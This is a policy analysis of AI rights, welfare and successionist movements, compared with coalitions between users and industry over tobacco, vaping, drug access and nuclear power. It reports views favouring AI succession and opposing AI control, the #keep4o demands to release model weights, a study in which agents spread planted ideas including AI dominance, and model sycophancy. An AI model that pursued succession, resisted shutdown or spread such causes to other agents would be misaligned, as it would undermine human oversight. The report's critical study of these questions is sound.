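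The Sentience Institute is closer to a research group than a campaign. It studies how people begin to extend moral concern to beings they had ignored, mainly farmed animals and what it calls digital minds. Brakel quotes it as supporting legal personhood for sentient beings, on the grounds that legal rights improved the lives of groups of humans who had lacked them. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, lists surveys, journal articles and experiments among the institute's work for the year, but no lobbying. Its page on the donation site Every.org, *Sentience Institute*, classes it as a small organisation. By late 2023 it had spent about $228,000 that year, nearly three-quarters of it on research. The Brockmans' gift of $25 million to the accelerationists' campaign network was more than 100 times that amount.

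These groups have so far had little influence on legislatures. In November 2025 an Ohio committee held hearings on an exclusion bill, a state bill that bars AI legal personhood or declares AI non-conscious. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* record, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the safety groups that later rejected the federal preemption draft, testified in favour. TechNet, an association of technology companies, testified against the bill on 13 November. This does not indicate that TechNet shares UFAIR's beliefs, because a company can oppose an exclusion bill for reasons unrelated to the interests of AI systems.

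### The campaign to save GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, who began to protest within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In late September it confirmed that it moved some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had selected, which angered users again. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did not reverse the decision.

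*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that described the change as coercive were more likely to use the language of rights. Lai is referring to the rights of users to choice, consent and a voice in what the company does.

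Posts collected over a longer period give a similar impression. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 27,560 made a specific claim. Users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility in 46% of those posts, and wanted access to GPT-4o in 42%. They objected to changes in the model's behaviour, such as those caused by safety mechanisms, in about 21%. They raised rights or welfare in only 12%, and that category also includes claims about humans and users, so the share about the model's own rights was probably smaller.

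Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the disputed one. The percentages are approximate, because a human researcher has so far checked only 200 posts, and checked them for the reasons users gave but not for their claims. But the gap between 46% and 12% is wide enough that even a fairly large error would not close it.

Three days before OpenAI retired the model, the campaigners published the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), which accuses the company of deceiving subscribers with promises about the model's future. They asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate, and threatened to cancel their subscriptions together. So on consumer protection, they wanted more government scrutiny of an AI company.

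They also made requests that would weaken oversight. They demanded a "Safety Waiver", complaining that OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations harmed disabled users. They also asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's text-only weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run it, and neither OpenAI nor a regulator could recall every copy if it proved harmful.

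The movement cites Lai as proof that the revolt was a predictable result of taking away users' choice, but Lai described the findings only as associations that other factors might explain.

Estimates of the movement's size depend on whether one counts people who used GPT-4o daily or people who petitioned to keep it. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The campaigners objected that the company had counted about 800 million people, most of them on free accounts without access to the model. If so, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people. More than 22,000 people signed a petition on Change.org, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*.

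The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) holds up Anthropic as an example for OpenAI because Anthropic had promised to preserve its models' weights and interview each model before retirement. Users and rights groups may not stay allied for long, because users who want GPT-4o back would probably be less enthusiastic about its right to leave. The AI Rights Institute warns people with AI companions that a free system might not want to remain anyone's girlfriend or best friend.

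### AI welfare researchers and company programmes

People who study AI welfare have more money and better access to AI companies than the rights groups. Among the companies, Anthropic has the most developed welfare programme. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, it hired a welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, and helped an outside group, Eleos AI Research, assess the welfare of a model. It also began to discuss welfare in its technical reports on new models, and introduced a "bail button" for models that show distress. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness in 2025, three years after the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said that one of its models had feelings. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

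Philanthropists began to fund the field on a larger scale in 2025. The newsletter issue *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a call from the Digital Sentience Consortium (Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund) as the first large funding call for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The money pays for research fellowships, support for people who want to move into the field, and projects on law and governance. A later issue, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, lists two new organisations, Reciprocal Research, which tests for AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies its social consequences.

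AI welfare researchers disagree about rights. Some think welfare is too modest a goal. They argue that an AI system able to plan, negotiate and speak for itself is more like a human adult than an animal, so it needs the right to own property and make contracts more than it needs a kind owner. Others reply that economic rights would mostly benefit the most capable systems, which need help least, and would do little for simpler systems that might suffer. Still others would prefer that nobody create sentient AI, at least until people know how to avoid causing it pain.

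AI welfare researchers have ties mainly to supporters of regulation. Anthropic, which has the largest welfare programme, is also a major funder of the campaign for stronger AI rules. Many welfare researchers and their funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Much of the safety coalition also came from this movement. Some coalition research suggests that existing contacts shape early partnerships. If so, welfare researchers are more likely to work with safety groups than with accelerationists.

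Anthropic's measures are voluntary, however, and burden it little compared with a legal right. The company can preserve a model's weights this year and stop next year, because no court or outside body can hold it to the promise. Its programme is good evidence that a company will study AI welfare, but little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a law that let an AI system refuse deletion.

### The case for AI succession

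Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out an early version of the successionist position in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to surpass human intelligence and to carry human culture forward without human bodies. He regarded them as humanity's children, because people would design and teach them, and thought people could step aside as parents eventually do. He thought some people might join their successors by copying their minds into machines. In *Robot* (1999), he expected fully automated companies to do most of the world's work, and proposed that people use laws and taxes to make those companies support them in retirement.

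Comparing AI successors to children makes replacement sound gentle, but it obscures the question of consent. Parents usually choose to have children, and those children don't normally replace other families. A few laboratories could build the successors Moravec describes even if most people objected.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argues that succession is inevitable. He says that humanity doesn't agree on how to run the world and that no one can impose a single view. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence functions and to keep going after machines reach the human level. He also expects the most intelligent agents to gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will take over, and thinks we should welcome this as a new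 stage in the history of the universe.

Sutton's premises support, at most, a forecast that AI will succeed humanity. Someone could accept them all and still consider that outcome a disaster, so welcoming it requires a separate argument. Someone who thinks governments could enforce a treaty on AI would reject the forecast itself. Sutton dislikes such control. He compares demands for central control of AI with demands for central control of people, and prefers cooperation among agents with different goals.

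Daniel Faggella, the founder of the AI research and media company Emerj, is more selective about what should replace us. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would want it, rather than humanity, to determine the future. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. Faggella fears that the current race between companies will produce something unworthy, perhaps a powerful machine with no conscious experience. He therefore favours international coordination of AI development, and he thinks oversight could help bring about a good succession. His standard is hard to apply, however, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine.

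Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian engineer who wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, began to sketch out "effective accelerationism" in 2022. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, an early 2024 article by Dodds, traces the idea to a contested theory in physics. Energy in a closed system tends to spread out until nobody can use it, and the physicist Jeremy England has proposed that the universe favours forms of matter, including life, that speed this up. Verdon concludes that our purpose is to use as much energy as possible, which requires ever greater intelligence, first in the form of capitalism and then in the form of AI as capable as humans. He has said he is comfortable with the possibility of machines replacing biological humans. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who supports effective accelerationism, regards such a replacement as evolution rather than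 extinction.

Even if England is right about physics, nobody has a duty to help a natural tendency along. People resist many natural tendencies, such as disease. Many of Verdon's followers don't rely on the physics. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that for him the movement was about solving present problems through faster progress.

The four disagree about oversight, which is the policy that matters most here. A belief in succession doesn't by itself predict opposition to it. Verdon opposes attempts to delay or control AI, and Sutton opposes central control, but Faggella wants governments to coordinate before anyone builds a successor. Moravec expected people to restrain automated companies by law for as long as they could.

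Political organisation is hard to find among them. Malcolm Collins, who leads a movement to raise birth rates, looked for effective accelerationist allies and told Dodds that they did not "seem to have conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". Dodds did find a gathering of about 65 people and a rave that Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored. Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors in San Francisco in 2025. These events show that the ideas attract people in the AI industry, but not that supporters are organised to lobby for them.

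The strongest link to political money is Marc Andreessen, who endorsed effective accelerationism in 2023 and later helped fund Leading the Future. Judging by its advertising, the network has never asked voters to accept AI as humanity's successor. Andreessen's money is evidence of an accelerationist coalition with at least one funder who likes Verdon's slogans. It would be evidence of a successionist coalition if the network began to defend the independence of AI systems when its donors had nothing to gain commercially.

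### What the public thinks

An American poll found little support for AI rights in June 2026, the same month that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal form for "non-human corporations". Brakel cites the Voters' Voice Poll by the news service The Center Square and the polling company Noble Predictive Insights. Among registered voters, 77% said that people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The remaining 12% gave neither answer. Brakel reports no sample size or margin of error, but no plausible margin would close the 66-point gap.

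The answer options matter more, because one of them included both "always" and "controlled by humans". A voter who wanted both human control and protection from cruelty would probably have chosen that option. The poll is therefore a better measure of opposition to AI independence than of indifference to AI welfare.

For its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, the Sentience Institute asks nationally representative samples of US adults about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. Moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly between the 2021 and 2023 waves, according to Pauketat. In 2023, 69% of respondents supported banning sentient AI, and 38% supported giving it legal rights.

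Some people must support both a ban and rights. If 70% of a sample favour a ban and 40% favour rights, the total is 110%, so at least 10% favour both. With 69% and 38%, the minimum is 7%. The overlap could include everyone who favours rights.

These views are consistent because a ban concerns whether anyone should create a sentient machine, while rights concern how to treat one that already exists. Someone can oppose breeding dogs for fights and still want to protect dogs that were bred illegally. A person who takes machine suffering seriously might even support a ban because of the rights. If a sentient system would have a claim not to be deleted, the safest course is not to create one. Others may want a ban because they consider sentient AI dangerous, and rights because they would feel guilty about mistreating it.

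Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found much less support for a ban in a different survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, they questioned 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. By "subjective experience" they meant that a system has its own point of view, from which it perceives things and can feel, for example, pleasure or pain. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Among the researchers, 66% disagreed.

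Wording may explain part of the difference from the Sentience Institute's results. "Sentient AI" is familiar from films, while "subjective experience" is a technical term that Dreksler and colleagues explained to respondents. Their scale also had a neutral midpoint and an "I don't know" option, and more than a quarter of the public took no side on a government ban. Each respondent saw only seven of the fourteen statements in that part of the survey, so the results are less precise than the full sample size suggests.

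Dreksler and colleagues also asked how people should treat an AI system if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Most respondents in both groups wanted such a system to answer for its actions and behave honestly. They gave the least support to autonomy, political rights such as voting, and "computing rights" such as access to energy and maintenance. Even so, 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers supported computing rights. Support for protecting these systems' welfare was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

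Respondents doubted that any such system existed yet. The median member of the public put the probability at 5% in 2024, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. If people come to believe in machine feelings as quickly as they expect, questions that begin "if AI were sentient" will become less hypothetical, and support for rights and support for a ban could both grow without anyone changing their moral views.

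### AI systems as advocates

Some groups present AI systems as advocates. UFAIR names an AI system, Maya, as a founder and lists other systems as ambassadors and co-authors. A donor to the Sentience Institute signed a message on Every.org as "Iris", described as a persona running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although the account has a human name. For *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights*, Tomlinson and Torrance (2026) asked several language models to propose rights for themselves and then combine the proposals into a set they could all agree on.

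An answer to such a request is weak evidence that a model wants anything. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes a great deal about rights and robots that demand them, so a model asked for a list of rights will usually supply one. Agreement among several models may reflect similar training. Some models also tend to agree with whatever their user seems to believe. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind Maya, because the update had made it too flattering.

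AI agents can also spread support for a cause to one another. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted ideas in one of a small team of AI agents sharing a coding project, then checked whether the others adopted them. Concern for AI welfare spread to agents built on nearly all the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among some models, but several of the more capable ones resisted it. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread.

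Papadopoulos and colleagues planted the cause among the agents after refining the message over several rounds to make it spread. Concern for whales spread readily too, which suggests that the agents were open to harmless causes in general. But language about consciousness and survival tended to appear in the most contagious messages whatever their subject, so AI welfare may have some advantage over other causes. In lobbying, a person could therefore recruit many AI "supporters" at little cost. Legislators would have good reason to discount their number and ask which people had set them to work.

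### Positions on oversight and law

No single bill would satisfy all these groups. Requiring an independent review before deleting an AI system would please UFAIR but do little for a user who wants to keep talking to GPT-4o. Faggella could support limits on AI development that Verdon would oppose.

| Group or author | Shutdown of AI systems | Limits on development | Legal standing for AI | Developer liability |
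|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFAIR | Wants a review panel before a company resets or deactivates a named system | No demand in its 2025 release | Wants recognition as participants; disclaims a demand for personhood | No demand in its 2025 release |
| AI Rights Institute | Accepts loss of computing power as a penalty | Opposes acceleration; proposes no cap | Wants personhood with duties for independent systems | Would shift liability to qualifying AI systems |
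| Sentience Institute | Research focus; no campaign | Surveys public support for bans | Supports legal personhood for sentient beings | Research focus; no campaign |
| #keep4o movement | Opposed GPT-4o's retirement; wants its weights released | Objects to safety routing | Mainly demands rights for users | Wants regulators to investigate OpenAI for deceiving customers |
| AI welfare researchers and company programmes | No common position; Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models | Divided; some oppose creating sentient AI | Divided | No common position |
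| Moravec | Expects human control to end eventually | Does not seek them | Expects automated companies to operate under human law for a time | Would tax automated companies to support people |
| Sutton | Opposes central control of AI | Opposes central limits | Prefers cooperation between people and AI | Not part of the argument |
| Faggella | Wants human control until a worthy successor exists | Favours international coordination | Would let a worthy successor determine the future | Not part of the argument |
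| Verdon | Opposes attempts to control AI | Opposes them | Not part of the argument | Not part of the argument |

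## When have users and patients sided with an industry against its regulators?

Disputes over nicotine and over access to medicines are the closest precedents for an alliance between AI rights groups and AI companies. In both, people who depended on a product asked for some of the same changes as the companies that sold it, and both disputes lasted long enough for researchers to trace who paid whom. Three questions help distinguish a lasting coalition from one of convenience: whether the users' group existed before the industry funded it, whether its beliefs changed afterwards, and whether the partners stayed together once the measure that united them had passed or failed.

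### Smokers' rights groups

By the late 1980s, local campaigns for smoke-free laws were succeeding in the United States, and tobacco companies had too little public trust to oppose them openly. *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013) reconstructs the companies' response, mainly from once-secret industry documents. R.J. Reynolds used field coordinators to recruit smokers, hold meetings, and hand out petitions, letters to editors and a telephone script. In 1993 Philip Morris created the National Smokers Alliance with help from the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller. Philip Morris presented the alliance as independent but supplied almost all its money, and the alliance's president had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller.

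Real smokers joined these groups, and some no doubt resented the new laws. But the groups did not exist before the companies funded them, so they had no earlier positions for the funding to change. The companies phased out the groups in the late 1990s and early 2000s because the groups had failed to stop local smoke-free laws. In 2007, *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* still found no organised smokers' lobby apart from the pro-tobacco one.

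Philip Morris had more success with organisations that already had reasons to agree with it. From 1988 it gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) $75,000 a year for three years to support a project on civil liberties at work, according to an ACLU official's letter quoted in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* The ACLU regarded smoking as a private matter and worked with the company on laws to protect smokers' jobs. The ACLU had defended individual liberty since 1920, so the grant probably affected its priorities more than its beliefs.

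Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group founded in 1984, received at least $5.3 million from tobacco companies between 1991 and 2002. A Reynolds coordinator said anti-tax groups were natural partners because the company did not have to defend tobacco to them. In 1995 Philip Morris wanted Congress to strip the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, of any power over tobacco, and planned a "broad non-tobacco-based attack" on the agency. Citizens for a Sound Economy ran radio advertisements accusing the FDA of causing deaths by approving drugs too slowly. Patients had made the same complaint for years for reasons unrelated to tobacco.

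That partnership lasted through a series of disputes, from President Clinton's health plan to a federal lawsuit against the industry. The group's two successors were still opposing tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws in 2012. Fallin and colleagues, who work in tobacco control, attribute this continuity to the industry's efforts. One would also expect it from people who generally oppose taxes and regulation, regardless of who funds them.

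### Vapers' associations

E-cigarettes, or vapes, heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine. They went on sale around 2007, and many buyers were smokers trying to quit. These users had their own reason to oppose regulators, because they feared losing the product that had got them off cigarettes. When the European Union was drafting its Tobacco Products Directive of 2014, vapers emailed members of the European Parliament to demand that e-cigarettes remain consumer products rather than be regulated as medicines. They won on that point, but manufacturers wanted the same thing, so the emails may not have decided the matter.

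*Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* (Jerzyński, Harding and Stimson, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 52 such groups. Smokers who had switched to vaping or another nicotine product founded all of them. The groups' combined income in their last full year was $309,810, more than half of which went to one group. Thirty-one had no funding, and only 13 people held paid posts across all the groups. Three groups had accepted donations from vaping companies, and none reported money from tobacco or drug companies. For comparison, the survey cites a $160 million grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which campaigns against flavoured vapes.

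Staff at an organisation that promotes safer nicotine products wrote the survey, and the groups reported their own finances. A group funded through an intermediary could also truthfully report no tobacco company funding. Tobacco Tactics' *Lobby Groups*, a directory compiled by critics of the industry, reports that the Consumer Choice Center set up and funded the World Vapers' Alliance. The center had taken money from the four largest international tobacco companies. Even so, most vapers' associations look very different from the National Smokers Alliance, because their founders had switched products and formed their opinions before anyone offered them money.

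Vapers don't always side with the industry, either. *Building an analytical framework for tobacco-related information on social media* describes posts by vaping advocates who accuse "Big Tobacco" of working with governments to destroy small vape businesses. The researchers selected the posts as examples of misinformation, so we can't tell from them how common the accusation is. The accusation has some logic, because a large company can more easily pay for an approval process that would ruin a small one.

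Suspicion of industry ties had consequences for vapers' groups, whether or not it was justified. According to Jerzyński and colleagues, some governments excluded the groups from consultations, and the conference of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty denied some of them observer status. The suspicion may be a case of the devil shift, the tendency to see political opponents as more malicious and powerful than they are. Exclusion may have left the groups with fewer potential allies outside the industry.

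### How vaping divided public health experts

Tobacco control experts had worked together for decades, helped by a common enemy, but e-cigarettes brought two of their aims into conflict. Supporters of harm reduction want smokers who can't or won't give up nicotine to switch to a less dangerous source of it. Supporters of abstinence want people to stop using nicotine altogether and worry that vapes will attract teenagers and make smoking seem normal again.

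Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019), in *E-Cigarettes*, studied how deep the split went by examining 90 health organisations' responses to proposals for a Scottish law and interviewing 18 people from health bodies. The interviewees described insults and broken professional friendships. "Now it's public health fighting among itself", one academic complained. The organisations agreed far more in their written responses than the interviews suggest. Eighty-four of the 90 supported a minimum age of 18 for buying e-cigarettes, and 76 supported limits on advertising. The serious division was over a ban on vaping in public places, which 54 supported and 11 opposed, while 25 took no clear position.

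The organisations could have campaigned together on age limits and advertising, but interviewees recalled no attempt at a joint statement. They said officials found it hard to regulate when experts disagreed, and that the argument had drawn money and attention away from tobacco taxes and services that help people quit. From 1994 to 2006, Philip Morris USA tried to exploit differences within tobacco control through a plan called Project Sunrise, but Weishaar and colleagues attributed this split to weak evidence, a fast-changing market, media attention and different values.

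Despite the quarrel, Scotland's 2016 law introduced the age limit and advertising restrictions that most health bodies wanted, but it did not ban vaping in public places. The differences between countries were larger. *Policy Debates Regarding Nicotine Vaping Products in Australia* contrasts Britain and New Zealand, where most health bodies came to see vaping as a way to stop smoking, with Australia, where they did not. Britain and New Zealand let shops sell vapes as consumer products, while Australia for years required a prescription. In each country the rules matched the view of most health bodies, but this alone doesn't show which influenced the other.

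The US FDA has regulated tobacco products since 2009. In 2026 the industry won several concessions with little visible help from vapers. In May the agency authorised fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who used them showed no statistically significant increase in quitting compared with those who used tobacco-flavoured ones. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network opposed the decision in *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026).

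The same month, the FDA decided to let companies launch some nicotine products before it had fully vetted them. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the decision followed months of complaints from lobbyists close to the White House, and that officials who enforce the rules learned of it the night before. Marty Makary, who resigned as head of the FDA that month, later said White House and health department aides had pressed for more vape approvals (Raw Story, *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims*, 2026). In August an appeals court overturned the agency's rejection of more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, 2026). An industry that can lobby the White House and win in court has less need for its customers' political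 support.

### AIDS activists and faster drug approval

In the 1980s the FDA could take several years to approve a drug, and many people with AIDS died within that time. ACT UP, a protest group founded in 1987, confronted the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Its members learned the science of drug trials and proposed detailed changes.

According to *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, the FDA created formal ways in 1987 for patients to obtain experimental drugs outside clinical trials. A fast-track initiative followed in 1988, then a "parallel track" in 1990 for people who could not join a trial. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits activists with speeding up drug approval by at least two years and winning patients places on federal decision-making bodies.

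Drug companies also wanted faster approval, but ACT UP had begun campaigning for it without their money or permission, and it also attacked them over prices. In September 1989 its members protested inside the New York Stock Exchange against the price of AZT, the first approved HIV drug, and the manufacturer cut the price within days.

The regulators also moved towards the activists' position. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease research, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that the old rules for trials suited other diseases but not HIV, and that the activists knew it. Once patients had a voice inside the agencies, they could pursue their aims without an industry partner. The reforms outlasted the protests, and companies still use the fast track for many other diseases. But early access did not always give patients the best outcome,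 because a drug released before its trials finish may turn out to be useless or harmful.

### Industry money for patient organisations

Many later patient organisations have taken money from drug companies. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* reports that in 2022 industry supplied 98% of the funding for the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations and two-thirds of the funding for the European Patients Forum. These two large umbrella bodies are not a representative sample. A 2026 review, *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, found that most patient organisations did not depend on industry money, though a few relied on it heavily.

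Companies choose whom to fund with their products in mind. *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) tested this using the payments that 74 drug companies made to 341 British patient organisations in 2020. It compared the diseases each organisation covered with the drugs each company sold or was developing. In an earlier American example, Eli Lilly gave 94% of its grants to organisations in three areas of medicine that produced 87% of its US sales in 2007, according to the systematic review *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*.

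It is less clear whether the money changes what patients' groups believe, and the same review found two studies with conflicting results. In one, every organisation that accepted industry support presented biased information about breast cancer screening, while those without such support questioned screening's value. The other found no link between funding and organisations' views on which drugs Canadian provinces should pay for. Neither study can show whether funding changes groups' views, because a company that funds only groups already friendly to its products will appear to have influenced them even if nobody changed their mind. Choosing groups this way still affects politics, because the friendly groups can afford staff and travel that the critical ones may not be able to.

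These relationships last longer than a single bill. Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski (2024), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland*, traced €13.7 million from 33 companies to 273 organisations between 2012 and 2020. Total funding from the ten companies that reported payments throughout the period rose. Ten organisations received 46% of the money. The partners have reason to keep cooperating, because a company selling a drug and the patients who need it will both want the state to pay for it year after year.

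### The right to try

The "right to try" campaign grew out of the case of Abigail Burroughs, who had terminal cancer and could not get an experimental drug. *“Right-to-Try” experimental drugs* recounts that her father, Frank, sued the FDA in 2003, arguing that dying patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed the first phase of trials. The courts eventually rejected the claim.

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, then took the idea to state legislatures. It drafted a model law in 2014, and Colorado passed the first right-to-try act that May. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* counts 21 states with such laws, most based on the institute's draft. By March 2018 there were 38, according to *Availability of Investigational Medicines*. President Trump endorsed a federal version in his State of the Union address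 and signed it in May 2018. The federal law lets patients with life-threatening conditions take a drug without the FDA's involvement once the drug has completed phase I trials, which mainly test safety in a small number of people.

The campaign blamed the FDA, which already granted more than 99% of the requests it received for experimental drugs. That figure leaves out patients whose doctors never applied, perhaps because of the paperwork. Still, the manufacturer was often the harder obstacle. *(R)evolution* points out that companies have no legal duty to provide an unapproved drug outside a trial. A company may have little to spare, or may worry that a very sick patient's death will count against the drug.

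Patients and companies wanted different things. Some patients' families used publicity to press companies directly, and *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* notes that several online petitions gathered more than 100,000 signatures each. Right-to-try laws did not give those families what they wanted, because a company could still refuse to supply the drug. A law requiring companies to supply it would have served patients better in that respect, but the industry would probably have opposed them.

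The patients' cause existed before the Goldwater Institute adopted it, and the think tank already favoured less regulation, so neither the patients nor Goldwater had to change their beliefs. After its federal victory, Goldwater went on to promote a second model law, for treatments made for a single patient. Like the tobacco companies' free-market allies, it objected to regulation in general, so it had reason to continue after the first measure was settled.

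### When alliances formed

Users sided with an industry most readily when a regulator limited their access to a product they already valued and the manufacturer was eager to sell it. This was true of vapers in Europe. It was true of people with AIDS only until a drug was approved, after which the price became the problem. It was often not true of families seeking experimental drugs, because the company itself had refused them.

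Tobacco companies needed such allies to speak for them because few people believed the companies themselves, and a former smoker's story is hard for a legislator to dismiss. *An Analysis of Arguments Advanced via Twitter in an Advocacy Campaign* found that the organisers of World Vape Day in 2020 encouraged personal testimonials for this reason. Disagreement among experts also helped vapers, because they could cite respected health bodies that supported them, while smokers opposing smoke-free laws could not.

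Free-market groups repeatedly linked users' complaints to a wider campaign against regulation, acting as the brokers that some coalition research describes. Organisations that oppose regulation on principle are therefore more likely than companies to build a lasting alliance for AI independence.

Lack of money made users' groups easier for industry to influence, but some vapers' groups had rules against accepting any industry money. Regulators' conduct may have mattered too. The FDA gave AIDS activists a role in its decisions, while several governments excluded vapers from theirs. These two cases make it plausible, but don't prove, that including users in decisions keeps them from siding with industry.

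The record partly supports the earlier prediction that companies will leave such alliances first. Tobacco companies abandoned the smokers' groups when the groups stopped being useful. But drug companies have stayed with patient organisations for years, because the patients' success keeps producing sales. An AI company would need a similar commercial reason to stay with an AI rights group.

### Two differences in the case of AI

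Smokers, vapers and patients spoke about their own lives, but in an alliance over AI rights, the party said to benefit would be the product itself. It is hard to ask whether a model was independent before the industry funded it, because no commercial model exists until a company has paid to build it. A drug company also profits when patients get the drug they asked for, whereas a developer would give up control of its property if a model gained the right to refuse deletion. People attached to a chatbot are more like vapers, since they speak about their own interests.

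The other difference is that companies can alter what the product says about its own wishes. R.J. Reynolds had to find smokers and give them a telephone script, and any of them could refuse to read it. A developer can train a model to say that it wants to keep running, or that it does not mind being switched off, and every copy will tend to give the same answer. The developer could also retrain the model to give the opposite answer before the next bill. Legislators who hear such testimony would need to know how the developer trained the model to talk about itself. Tobacco companies made the equivalent records public only after lawsuits forced them to.

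## When has a moral question split or crossed coalitions in technology policy?

Moral disagreements over a technology can also split allies and lead some of them to vote with old opponents. Nuclear power divided American environmentalists from the 1960s onwards. In 2001 some feminists and progressives joined religious conservatives in trying to ban human cloning. The dispute over fracking was equally bitter, but it left existing coalitions mostly intact.

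A dispute over AI rights would partly be about whose interests deserve weight for their own sake. Technology disputes are more often about how large a risk is, so it matters which kind of question split or cut across earlier coalitions.

### Nuclear power and the Sierra Club

In the early 1960s many American conservationists liked nuclear power because reactors seemed to remove the need to dam wild rivers. David Brower, executive director of the Sierra Club, had recommended reactors as an alternative to a dam at Echo Park. The club had no policy on nuclear power. When Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, bought land for a power plant in the Nipomo Dunes, the club objected because it wanted the dunes to become a state park.

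The Sierra Club's president, William Siri, was a biophysicist who thought reactors were safe. He negotiated a deal in which PG&E would leave the dunes alone if the club accepted a plant at Diablo Canyon, farther up the coast. The board approved it in May 1966 by 9 votes to 1 (Sierra Club Bulletin, 1967). The dissenter, a teacher named Frederick Eissler, argued that endorsing the site meant endorsing a dangerous technology.

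In *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, Schrepfer (1992) describes the dispute that followed. The board had heard that the canyon was a "treeless slot", but neither Siri nor the colleague who said so had been inside it. Martin Litton, a director who missed the meeting, had photographs of its very large oaks and rich shoreline. Litton and Eissler won Brower over, and their supporters forced the first membership referendum in the club's history. The board rewrote the question so that a "yes" vote would both protect the dunes and accept the plant. In April 1967, members backed the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225.

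Schrepfer thinks the members were mainly defending the club's credibility, not judging nuclear power. The later votes fit this reading. In 1968 members elected enough dissenters to control the board, which then opposed the plant. In 1969 the members rejected the new policy and, by three to one, Brower's slate of candidates. Brower resigned and founded Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against reactors and economic growth. His critics had also accused him of overspending and ignoring the board, and at least one historian thought the quarrel was essentially about money.

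The two organisations stayed separate, but their policies converged. In 1972 the Sierra Club's board twice declined to oppose nuclear power. Federal hearings then revealed that regulators had based their assurances about emergency cooling systems on computer models that no one had tested in a working plant, and in late 1973 the press reported a geological fault about two and a half miles from the Diablo Canyon plant. In 1974 the board voted to oppose new reactors until governments had dealt with safety, waste, weapons and the overuse of energy. In a survey, members agreed by 69% to 27%. The club still accepted the Diablo Canyon plant until May 1979, when it opposed licensing the plant two months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

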